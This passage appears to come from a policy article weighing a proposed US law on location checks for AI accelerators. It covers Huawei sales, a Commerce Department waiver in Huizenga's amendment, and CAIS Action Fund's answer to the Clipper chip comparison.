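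The satellite case is a fair warning, because the Act would not put a security mechanism on a Huawei accelerator. The Huawei figures are weaker evidence against tracking, since they cover sales in China, where the United States already restricted sales of its best accelerators. Huizenga's amendment would also require a yearly assessment of foreign competition and let the Commerce Department waive the rules if they placed an undue burden on American companies and conflicted with national security. The waiver might protect sales, but it would reduce the number of accelerators checked.

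One supporter, the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, has also answered the comparison with the Clipper chip, an encryption device whose keys the US government kept. It says that a location check would not let anyone decrypt the owner's data, and that companies would hold the location information and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The first point is sound, but the second leaves out that the June text would also let the Commerce Department verify locations itself and keep its own record of who has each accelerator. A foreign government worried about surveillance would have reason to ask who could read that record.
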